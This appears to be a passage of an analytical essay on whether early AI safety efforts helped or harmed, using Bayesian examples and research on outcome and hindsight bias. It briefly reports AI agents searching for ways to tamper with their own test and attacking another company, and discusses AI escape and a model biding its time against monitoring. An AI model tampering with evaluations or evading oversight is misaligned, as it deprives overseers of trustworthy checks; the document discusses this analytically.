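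The low probability of little effect depends mainly on one guess, the 0.2 in the table. Someone who thinks companies would quite probably have let independent investigators in anyway might change it to 0.4. With the same four facts, the probabilities are then 37.5% for help, 37.5% for harm and 25% for little effect. The evidence from 2026 gives some reason to think the early efforts mattered, but hardly any reason to think they helped rather than harmed, or the reverse.

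### An insider's mixed assessment

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts written early in the year by a member of the AI safety community, concludes that the community hasn't yet lost, though the author is more pessimistic than in 2024. Safety researchers had hoped companies would promise to stop if their models became too dangerous, but the author now thinks such voluntary promises are unlikely to hold. Even Anthropic had loosened its own. Several ambitious research programmes had not paid off, and the US administration openly opposed AI safety work.

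The good news in the series is that most government institutes and company safety teams have survived, and many have grown. Practical alignment methods have worked on more capable models than some people expected. The examples of danger have also become more concrete, and the author thinks people are more reasonable about concrete dangers than about abstract arguments.

Within a year of this assessment, events had weakened one of the author's reasons for hope and one of the reasons for pessimism. The author was encouraged that models were bad at acting covertly and had not tried to sabotage the labs' work, but a few months later OpenAI's agents spent days looking for ways to tamper with their own test. The administration that had opposed AI safety, meanwhile, signed an agreement to bring in outside auditors.

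The author also counts the quality of Anthropic's models as good news, because it makes plans that depend on Anthropic having some of the best models more plausible. The author is more ambivalent about the company's commercial success, and finds it sad that, partly because of that success, the safety community hardly exists independently of Anthropic. Critics who think the efforts did harm count the models' quality as part of the damage, because it adds another strong competitor to the race. More evidence that the models are good won't resolve this disagreement, because both sides already accept that they are.

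## What the final outcome would and would not settle

The end of the AI transition will not by itself settle whether early safety efforts helped or harmed. That depends on how they changed the chance of a catastrophe, and we will see only one outcome. The efforts could have reduced the chance even if a catastrophe happens, or increased it even if none does.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would have been 20% without the efforts, and that they either cut it to 15% or raised it to 25%. Suppose also that someone considers these two possibilities equally likely before seeing the transition end safely. The probability of a safe ending was 85% if the efforts helped and 75% if they harmed, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.13. The probability that they helped therefore rises from 50% to 53%. A catastrophe would have lowered it to 37.5%, since 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.25) = 0.375.

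A safe outcome would hardly help us tell whether early safety efforts had reduced the danger by a quarter, which would be a great achievement, or increased it by a quarter, which would be a terrible mistake. To go from 50% to 95% confident about which had happened, we would typically have to watch the AI transition in about a hundred worlds like ours, all with the same efforts.

The table shows how large the effects must be before the outcome is strong evidence. In every row, help and harm start out equally probable.

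| Risk if the efforts helped | Risk if they harmed | Probability of help after survival | Probability of help after catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 20.1% | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| 15% | 25% | 53% | 37.5% |
| 1% | 39% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |

The effects in the first row are about as large as those in the argument over ChatGPT, and at that size the outcome is almost worthless as evidence. In the third row, a catastrophe would be strong evidence of harm, but survival would still be weak evidence of help. The probability of survival if the efforts helped is at most 1, so survival's likelihood ratio is at most 1 divided by the probability of survival if they harmed. Raising the probability that the efforts helped from 50% to 75% takes a ratio of 3, which is possible only if the risk of catastrophe, assuming the efforts harmed, was at least two thirds. Raising it to 95% is possible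 only if that risk was at least about 95%.

Survival would therefore be strong evidence against the view that the AI labs made catastrophe almost certain, but little evidence against the view that they raised the risk by five percentage points.

### What the record would add

Survivors would know much more than that they had survived. In the simple model, each effort removes a fraction k of the danger but brings AI forward by t years. Each lost year of preparation would have removed a fraction r of the danger, so the effort lowers the risk if k is greater than r × t. A full record of the transition would help survivors estimate k and r.

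Much of r depends on how hard alignment turned out to be. Chris Olah has drawn up a scale for this, and one of its marks is the steam engine. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* calibrates that mark with a rough estimate of the work people put into making steam engines safe, starting from the first ideas about steam power around 1700. The estimate can leave out the work of making the engines powerful because early engines worked quite well apart from often exploding. We can make such an estimate for steam because the safety work is finished. After the transition, historians could do the same for AI, though methods like RLHF make it harder to separate safety work from everything else.

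They could also see when the progress came. If researchers solved the decisive problems in the last few months, with the help of very capable AI, losing a week in 2018 probably did little harm. But then most early safety research would also have contributed little, so k would be small.

We would learn less from the record about safeguards that were never tested. A lock that no burglar tried may have been excellent or useless. If a monitoring system caught AI systems trying to escape, we would have direct evidence that the monitoring worked, and we could ask what would have happened without it. If no AI ever tried, we wouldn't know whether training had made the systems trustworthy or whether they were never going to be dangerous.

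Near-disasters are the most informative part of such a record, because they show both that the danger was real and what stopped it. They can still be evidence that early efforts helped or that they harmed. Suppose historians find five occasions on which an AI system nearly got out of control, and on three of them the safeguard that stopped it came out of early alignment research. Those safeguards would be evidence that the early research helped. But if the early efforts had also started a race that put the systems into use before anybody understood them, some of the five occasions would not have arisen without those efforts.

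Even if we knew k and r exactly, we might not know t, the amount of time by which a company brought powerful AI forward. Suppose we learn from the record that OpenAI's safety work removed 2% of the danger and that an extra year of preparation would have removed 5%. Founding OpenAI then lowered the risk if it brought powerful AI forward by less than 0.4 years, or about five months, and raised the risk if it brought it forward by more. Anthropic's critics and defenders already disagree about t in Anthropic's case, and survivors could continue to disagree, because t depends on when powerful AI would have arrived without the company, which nobody can observe.

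### Whether somebody else would have done it

People who helped build powerful AI often say somebody else would have done it anyway. Philosophers call an event overdetermined if it had two or more causes, each of which would have been enough by itself. If two people throw stones at a window and either stone would have broken it, each thrower can truthfully say the window would have broken without them.

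Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the early efforts were often like this, and that the "somebody else" was often another researcher who was worried about AI. By his account, DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to the first GPT models until Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 Irving and a colleague started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Researchers who described their work as alignment thus built early chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and those at each company could cite the other two as the "somebody else".

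An invented example shows how this affects the score. Two teams each do safety work that removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and each also develops a method that makes AI commercially useful. If either team had not existed, the other would have published the method two months later. If neither had existed, the method would have appeared three years later. Each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points of risk.

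| What we imagine removing | Acceleration it caused | Risk added | Risk removed | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 2 months | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Both teams | 36 months | 3.6 points | 1.0 point | +2.6 points |

The two teams together made the world more dangerous, even though each made it safer given that the other existed. Adding up the effects of many small efforts works only if each acceleration comes on top of the others. Here each team's work makes the other's almost redundant, so the separate effects add up to only four of the thirty-six months.

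In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such totals. We imagine the teams joining one at a time, note how much each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. A team adds 34 months if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so each gets 18 of the 36. This divides the blame fairly, but a team's share is not the difference that removing only that team would have made.

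Whether the example resembles the real history depends on who was outside the safety community and how far behind they were. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, points out that the leading labs never had much of a lead. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. In 2024, Yann LeCun, who co-founded Meta's AI laboratory, was still unconvinced by the arguments about AI risk, so fear of AI can't explain why that laboratory exists.

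This is decent evidence that the leaders were replaceable by 2024. It is much weaker evidence that they were replaceable in 2019, since a company can follow closely behind a leader without being able to make the same advances alone. According to Karen Hao, GPT-3 and ChatGPT led Meta to start building large models. xAI is also not clearly an outsider, since Elon Musk founded it after co-founding OpenAI, and he was on the panel about AI takeover that Matthews heard in 2015.

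The same doubt applies to the benefits. If the labs were going to appear anyway, perhaps interpretability research was too, since companies want to understand their products, as one of Matthews's readers argued. People who defend the early efforts tend to say that the harm would have happened anyway and that the benefits came from those efforts, and critics tend to do the reverse. Both positions remain possible because nobody can observe what would have happened without the early efforts. Ngo complains that defenders of fast AI progress "can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation", but critics can just as easily construct better ones.

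Ngo is a harsh critic of the safety community and thinks it played a major role in advancing AI. But he declines to say with confidence that speeding AI up was bad for the world, because that judgment would require large-scale reasoning about consequences that he doesn't think he can do reliably.

### Counting the labs or the whole movement

A score can cover a person, an organisation or a whole movement, and whether it is positive or negative may depend on which we choose. This came up in a March 2026 discussion of capacity-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety, including through university groups, fellowships and conferences.

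Asya Bergal works on a capacity-building team at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that capacity-building programmes have had large effects on people's careers. In a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers, and a quarter named a university group. Bergal warns that these figures may be skewed, because the team found some respondents through the programmes themselves and respondents knew who was asking.

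The survey is evidence that capacity-building changed what people did, but not that the changes were good for the world. One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, recruiting people to worry about AI led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If we count those companies, the commenter wrote, capacity-building "has probably been strongly net negative to date", though it isn't clear we should count them.

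Bergal had heard versions of this argument and didn't find them very persuasive. If we blame capacity-building for the labs, we should also credit it with the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks, and Bergal's intuition is that a world without that movement would be worse off. Bergal also doubts that the acceleration was large enough to matter much, and thinks that people in the slower world would have faced the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare".

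Oliver Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about RLHF, also replied, and conceded more to the commenter. He finds it plausible, though not obvious, that the total effect is strongly negative if we include the labs. But anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits as broadly. The benefits include a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and a group of people whom others consult about what to do. He thinks these benefits may outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

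Three years earlier, a comment under the names of Habryka and Ben Pace was gloomier. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes it as saying that the movement had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Whichever of them wrote it was quite uncertain, but would have felt better about a world without any of the three labs. This needn't conflict with Habryka's later reply. Someone can wish that the labs had never existed and still think the movement did more good than harm, because the second judgement covers everything the movement did, not just its effect on the labs. Marginal Revolution agreed that the movement had been remarkably influential but disagreed about whether the influence was good.

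Counting costs and benefits equally broadly makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which is larger. It also makes the baseline harder to imagine, because a world without the whole movement would differ from ours far more than a world without one fellowship would.

Bergal recommends judging particular programmes for particular groups of people. Habryka also suggests looking at smaller units, and goes further in thinking that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. In Habryka's view, the bad kind mostly moves people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves, while the good kind puts them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

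There is better data on smaller units, such as individual programmes. Another commenter cited figures for former participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. About 78% were working on alignment, many of them independently, and 1.4% were working to make AI more capable. But the commenter who blamed capacity-building for the labs was worried about rare participants, not the average one. If one person in a thousand goes on to found a company like OpenAI, that person may matter more than the other 999, and figures on typical careers would look excellent whether or not that happened.

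### When only survivors write the history

If an AI catastrophe means human extinction, nobody will be left to record that the early efforts failed. Anyone who looks back on the transition will find that humanity survived it, however dangerous it was. Some philosophers conclude that survivors cannot learn anything about the danger from their survival.

The best-known version of this argument is about natural disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that we underestimate the frequency of events that could have killed us, because we can observe only histories in which someone survived. For example, we will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, however common such asteroids are. They call the histories we cannot observe the anthropic shadow.

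Let P be the probability that a huge volcanic eruption happened during some period, and Q the probability that humanity survives such an eruption. For people who exist afterwards, the probability that there was an eruption is

P × Q / (1 − P + P × Q)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven. The true chance was 5.5 times the estimate from the survivors' record. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record deserves "no confidence" as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

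If this is right, surviving the transition would be no evidence that the early efforts helped. Survivors would be certain to find that humanity had survived whether the risk had been 15% or 25%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a 50% probability that the efforts helped would stay at 50%. Survivors would also see fewer near-disasters than the danger would suggest, and so could underestimate it, because worlds with many near-disasters usually also had a disaster that left no survivors.

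Thomas (2024) disputes this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts that we couldn't have observed our own extinction, but argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. Thomas compares Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations of possible eruptions, with Jill, who has watched Earth the whole time from safety on Mars. Jill could have seen life on Earth end, so its survival is evidence for her that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth that Jill knows, and Thomas sees no reason why being Jack rather than Jill should tell either of them anything about volcanoes.

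The apparent bias comes from using only half of the evidence. Suppose an eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life, and Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations. We can then compare the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11.

- Given that life survived, a record with a single eruption is about 4 times as probable if P is 1/2. This is the effect that the shadow argument relies on.
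- But life is about 280 times as likely to survive eleven generations if P is 1/11.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1, so Jack should take the record more or less at face value.

Thomas allows that selection can destroy evidence in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten hundred-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, it shows nothing about the diet that none of them has died of a heart attack. It would show a good deal if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached a hundred. Survivors of the transition would seem closer to the second group, because nobody picked our world out of many for having survived.

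*Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar case with a hypothetical planet where disasters never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. For people there, a blue sky is obviously evidence about the disasters. The post compares the anthropic shadow to the Doomsday Argument, which is unpopular and also concludes that we underestimate the risk of extinction.

The dispute isn't quite over, because Thomas assumes that our confidence in a chance event should match its known chance even when the event affects how many people ever live, and he expects some philosophers to object. But his comparison of Jack and Jill is persuasive, and if it is right, survivors of the transition may raise their confidence from 50% to 53% like anyone else.

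Unless the early safety efforts had enormous effects, the argument affects only whether survivors should put the probability that those efforts helped at 50% or 53%. If the efforts had either cut the risk to 5% or raised it to 95%, survivors would put that probability at 50% on one view and 95% on the other.

Even if Thomas is right, selection still has one effect. We can already predict that any human historians who look back after the transition will lean slightly towards thinking the efforts helped, but that gives us no reason to lean that way now. In the example, the 37.5% after catastrophe balances the 53% after survival, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to hold the lower estimate.

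### When the transition would be over

Extinction would have a date, but it isn't obvious when a successful transition would end, because the transition includes the "immediate aftermath" of AI overtaking people at most important work, and nobody has said how long that lasts.

A few years without a catastrophe would not show that the danger had passed. Suppose that after AI overtakes people, there is either no further danger or a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. In the dangerous case, the world still has a 90% chance of getting through the first ten years, so ten years without a catastrophe would favour safety by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A hundred such years would raise the ratio to 2.7.

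Some safety work might also postpone a failure instead of preventing it. A commenter on Bergal's post distinguishes methods that control today's systems from methods that would keep working however capable AI becomes. The commenter fears that the first kind may mostly backfire if it speeds up AI without leading to the second. Historians writing while the first kind still worked would praise its inventors, but if it later failed, any surviving historians would reach the opposite verdict about the same work.

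We could say that the transition ends when the yearly chance of losing control of AI falls below some low figure, such as the risk from asteroids. This is a sensible definition, but people would have to estimate that chance before they could declare the transition over, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity would look much like a safe one.

Knowing that humanity survived would also not be enough to judge how good the future is. Suppose that without the efforts, humanity had an 80% chance of survival and a surviving civilisation would have been worth 100 units. The efforts raise the chance to 85%, but they also help a few companies or governments gain lasting control, which reduces the future's worth to 90. The expected value falls from 80 to 76.5, even though humanity is more likely to survive. To judge this, we would have to trace the effects of that control over centuries, and we would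 soon run out of evidence.

### How much of "not yet" means "never fully"

We could later learn some of what we don't know now. Survivors could find out roughly how hard alignment was, which safeguards worked under pressure and how near the world came to disaster. They might also read companies' private records, which could show whether Google, for example, was about to release its own chatbot in 2022. With luck, they would have AI systems that could model alternative histories far better than anyone can today. These systems might estimate average effects well, such as how much sooner a technology tends to arrive when one more company pursues it, but nobody could check the estimates against a history that didn't happen.

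How much this would help depends on the effort. Redwood Research's early work on AI control gave companies little to sell, so its t is probably small. If the record showed that a method from that work had stopped a takeover that nothing else would have stopped, reasonable people would agree that the work had helped, at least with the transition. So we might eventually be able to say whether this effort helped.

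OpenAI is a harder case, because whether its founding helped or harmed depends on how many months or years it saved. Private records from its competitors could narrow the range of estimates. They could settle the question if the whole range fell on one side of the break-even point. Otherwise, the answer would remain a matter of opinion.

The effect of the movement as a whole will probably remain the least certain. Judging it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody spent the years after 2000 warning about AI, and the more that world differs from ours, the less we can infer about it from our own history. Survivors might become fairly confident about whether the movement helped or harmed if its effects were very large, but they may end up little more certain than we are if it changed the risk by only a few percentage points.

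## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

People looking back on the transition may feel much surer than their evidence allows about whether the early safety efforts helped or harmed, because knowing an outcome changes how people judge the decisions that led to it.

Suppose an entrepreneur founded an AI laboratory in 2015, the evidence at the time gave a 10% chance that it would lead to disaster, and the disaster happened. One historian shows outcome bias: she agrees that the chance was 10% but calls the decision foolish, though she would have called it sensible if all had gone well. Another shows hindsight bias by saying that anybody in 2015 could have seen that the chance was more like 50%. A careful look at the evidence from 2015 might correct the second historian, but it wouldn't help the first, who already has the probability right.

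### The same operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tried to isolate outcome bias by telling people the probabilities, so that hindsight bias couldn't explain the results. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. One case was about a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students read two versions of the case at different points in the questionnaire, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died.

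The operation is worth the risk on these figures. The man can expect to live ten more years without it. Even if the promised fifteen years apply only to patients who survive the surgery, operating gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years, with less pain. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the students rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. They rated the two equally the rest of the time, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

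Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by showing each person only one ending. They reused the heart operation scenario with 692 people recruited online. Some read that the doctor chose the operation and others that the patient did. Everyone rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | d |
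|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. For the doctor's decision, the standard deviation was 0.84 after success and 1.55 after failure, or about 1.25 combined. Dividing the difference in averages, 1.36, by 1.25 gives a d of about 1.1. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 1.1 means there is a 78% chance that a random person who read about a success will give a higher rating than a random person who read about a failure. The chance is 71% for a d of 0.77 and would be 50% with no bias.

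These are large effects, but the average rating stayed above zero even after a failure. When the patient died in surgery, people moved from thinking the doctor was right towards thinking either choice was reasonable, but on average they didn't condemn the doctor.

Reading about a failure also seems to have led people to look for other faults. When explaining their ratings of the doctor's decision, 29 of those who read about a failure raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 of those who read about a success. Most of these concerns were that the patient should have made the choice himself, even though the doctor had made it in both versions.

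Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count in such ratings, and seven said no. But most people in the later study said yes. Only 44 thought outcomes should probably or definitely not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure, an effect size (d) of 0.64. With so few people, this estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

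The study was also limited to one scenario. People had to answer a question about how the operation ended before they rated the decision, which may have led them to give the ending more weight than they would in real life. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

Outcomes also affect whom people trust with the next decision. In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one.

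Switching was right if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck has many red cards. (If every mix was equally likely to begin with, the chance of another red is about two thirds.) The classmate who lost had therefore chosen better than the classmate who won. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. After the transition, governments and donors will have to decide whom to trust with whatever comes next, and they could easily favour people who were lucky over people who were careful.

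Even the result of an option that nobody took can affect how people judge a decision. In another of the experiments, a man could choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. When he took the $200, students rated his choice at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. People who judge the early safety efforts will have to imagine the world without them, and those who imagine a terrible one will judge the efforts more kindly.

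### What people think they knew

In a classic 1975 study of hindsight bias, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), people read 150 words about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then judged how probable each of four endings had been. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended. He told each of four other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened, so three of the groups heard something false.

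| Ending | Probability from people who heard no ending | Probability from people who heard that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

People thought whichever ending they heard about had been more likely all along. Fischhoff repeated the experiment with three other events, and the probability people gave to the reported ending rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

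Knowing the outcome also affected which facts people thought had mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. People who were told that the British won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11. Historians of AI will have far more material to choose from than this 150-word passage offered. They might treat the 2015 panel on AI takeover as a warning that everybody should have heeded if a catastrophe has happened, or as a curiosity if it hasn't.

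In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending. This barely helped, since the average rise was still 9.2 points.

Researchers have had mixed success in repeating that second experiment. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found the bias with a d of 0.60. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found the bias with a d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a database of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference between hindsight and foresight among 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12. An effect of that size means that a random person who knows the outcome has only a 53% chance of rating it as more probable than a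 random person who doesn't know it, compared with 66% for a d of 0.60.

The Brazilian estimate of 0.12 is printed with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided, so there may be a misprint. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failure, by Pinto in 2024, but the sentence it quotes from Pinto is nearly identical to one in the summary by Seda and colleagues. The two may well be reports of one project, in which case there is one success and one failure, not two failures. The average d of the two estimates, weighted by number of people, is about 0.44. That average could be misleading if the bias is strong in some groups and almost absent in others.

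Other results are just as uneven. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people gave the actual outcome a probability of about 61% in hindsight and 50% in foresight. But when people who had first answered in hindsight answered again in foresight, their average fell from 59% to 49%. This removed the bias almost entirely, whereas Fischhoff's participants had hardly reduced it.

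*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* even found a reversed effect, in which people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning of it than they had before. Yet their memory of what they had expected shifted by about seven points towards what happened, so the same person can apparently judge an outcome unforeseeable and still misremember having partly expected it.

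Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports a 2026 test by Hartmut Blank and colleagues on 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Some had preregistered their studies, which means they recorded their plans before they saw the results. Preregistration is supposed to protect researchers from hindsight bias, the tendency to find results obvious afterwards, but it made no difference to how expected they said their results were. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The test is indirect, because both groups could have been equally biased. Fischhoff, looking back in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), still sees the bias in many laboratories and real settings.

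It would therefore be rash to predict that everyone will call the end of the transition obvious. Hindsight bias seems more likely to gradually change what people remember expecting than to produce a general belief that the result was inevitable. The evidence for outcome bias is stronger, though the large replication used only one scenario.

### When the disaster doesn't come

A near-miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. People rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and higher than one whose mission failed, although all three managers had made the same decisions. People who knew about earlier near-misses also became more willing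 to take the same kind of risk.

An invented example shows how much information they discard. Suppose that near-misses happen in 10% of years under strong safeguards and 50% under weak ones, while disasters happen in 1% of years under strong safeguards and 5% under weak ones. We at first consider strong and weak safeguards equally likely, and then a near-miss happens that year.

Two people each start out 50% confident that the safeguards are strong. One records only that there was no disaster that year and becomes 51% confident, because that outcome had a 99% chance with strong safeguards and a 95% chance with weak ones. The other records the near-miss in the same year and drops to 17%, because a near-miss had a 10% chance with strong safeguards and a 50% chance with weak ones.

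In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, can be described either as an attack that did limited damage or as one where only luck limited the damage.

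Successful prevention causes a similar problem, since it removes the evidence that there was anything to prevent. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing them. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that it had been a false alarm.

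We would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or the fault had never been dangerous. Comparing countries that prepared differently is more informative. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States and Britain, but they too had few serious failures. This is decent evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the countries that did less also relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers.

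Direct evidence also shows that the fault was real. Engineers who set clocks forward in tests saw programs fail, and a few faults remained after the repairs. In Sheffield, a date error in a screening program gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed for months. Most plausibly, some repairs prevented serious harm, while others dealt with faults that people could have fixed cheaply when they appeared.

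We can make that judgement only because countries and companies acted differently. If AI turns out well, we will have no comparison like Italy, because the countries that spent nothing on AI safety will have gone through the same transition as everyone else.

### When the outcome is fair evidence

Judging by outcomes is sometimes reasonable. If we don't know what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that they ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey accept this, and note that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. This is why they told their students everything the doctor knew.

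Suppose that half of all founders are careful, and that careful founders cause a disaster 10% of the time and careless ones 40%. If we know only that a founder caused a disaster, the probability that they were careful falls from 50% to 20%, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. If things went well, it rises to 60%. Both changes are ordinary use of evidence, not bias. But if the founder's private papers later show in detail that the founder weighed every warning they had, we should think them careful whatever happened. Outcome bias is any effect the outcome still has on our judgement of their care once we know this.

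Hershey and Baron later asked, in *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), when such judgements are justified. According to Lipshitz's reply, also titled *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995), they argued that research on people who judge by outcomes had failed to show that these people were biased. Lipshitz objected that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of a fallacy called affirming the consequent. An example of the fallacy is to argue that a decision was careless because careless decisions end badly and this one did. The bad outcome doesn't prove carelessness, but it does make carelessness more likely, as the founder example shows, provided that careless decisions really do end badly more often. Lipshitz also thought that psychologists could study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias, which seems right.

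The people who ran AI companies have legal and commercial reasons to keep some of what they know private. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful as evidence when decision makers want to mislead the people evaluating them. So if a company's model caused a catastrophe, it would be fair to think worse of the company's leaders, at least until their records became public.

The more a founder's care could have changed the result, the more a bad result should lower our opinion of them. In the founder example, careless founders were four times as likely as careful ones to cause a disaster. The outcome of the whole transition probably depends much less on any one founder, so it should change our opinion of that founder much less.

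Outcomes can also be fair evidence about the odds in similar decisions later, just as we learn something about an unknown deck from each card we draw. Such evidence is useful for small AI incidents, which keep happening, but much less so for the transition itself, which happens once.

### The likely verdict after each ending

The experiments suggest how people might misjudge the early efforts after each possible outcome. But they studied judgements about surgery, card games, spacecraft and an old war, and the participants had no stake in the outcomes. For AI safety, we can use them to guess the direction of the errors but not their size.

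| Ending | Warnings | Founding of labs | Alignment methods and safety institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Obviously right | Reckless | Useless |
| Good result after visible danger | Right | Brave | Decisive |
| Good result without visible danger | Hysterical | Harmless | A waste of money |

Survivors of a catastrophe would probably remember the danger as greater than it had seemed. Suppose a fair estimate of the risk beforehand was 20%. If learning the outcome doubles the odds people think they would have given it, as it roughly did in Fischhoff's experiments, survivors would put the earlier risk at 33%, while people looking back after a safe ending would put it at 11%. Founding a lab could then look reckless to the survivors even if it had looked defensible at 20%. After a safe ending, a warning that had looked reasonable could look overwrought. If the Brazilian results are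 closer to the truth, both groups' estimates would stay near 20%, although outcome bias could still make them judge the decisions differently.

*Looking Backward and Forward (2016)* describes how an Italian court in 2012 sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison, and ordered them to pay 7.8 million euros, for failing to warn the public about an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeals court acquitted the scientists two years later.

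After a catastrophe, people would probably judge the warnings more favourably than the labs, because those who gave the warnings would have been right about the danger. That judgement could be too generous, since an accurate warning may still have inspired the lab that caused the catastrophe.

Public judgement would be hardest to predict if AI turned out well after visible danger. If people saw the close calls as disasters that almost happened, they would give a great deal of credit to the safeguards that prevented them, perhaps too much if the early efforts had also helped create the danger. If they focused instead on the fact that no disaster happened, they might conclude that AI had been manageable all along and prepare less for later dangers.

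If all went well and nobody saw any danger, alignment researchers would be in the same position as the programmers who worked on the Year 2000 problem. The better their methods had worked, the less they would have to show for them. Lab founders, however, might get generous credit. In the heart operation study, people held the decision maker more responsible after a success (an average rating of 6.01 out of 7) than after a failure (5.51).

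People with a stake in the verdict will probably prefer different explanations in hindsight. After a catastrophe, a founder would have reason to say it was inevitable because somebody else would have built the same thing, while a critic would have reason to say the founder should have foreseen it. After a quiet success, someone who had always wanted to go faster could say that AI was never dangerous, and someone who had warned about it could say the warnings worked.

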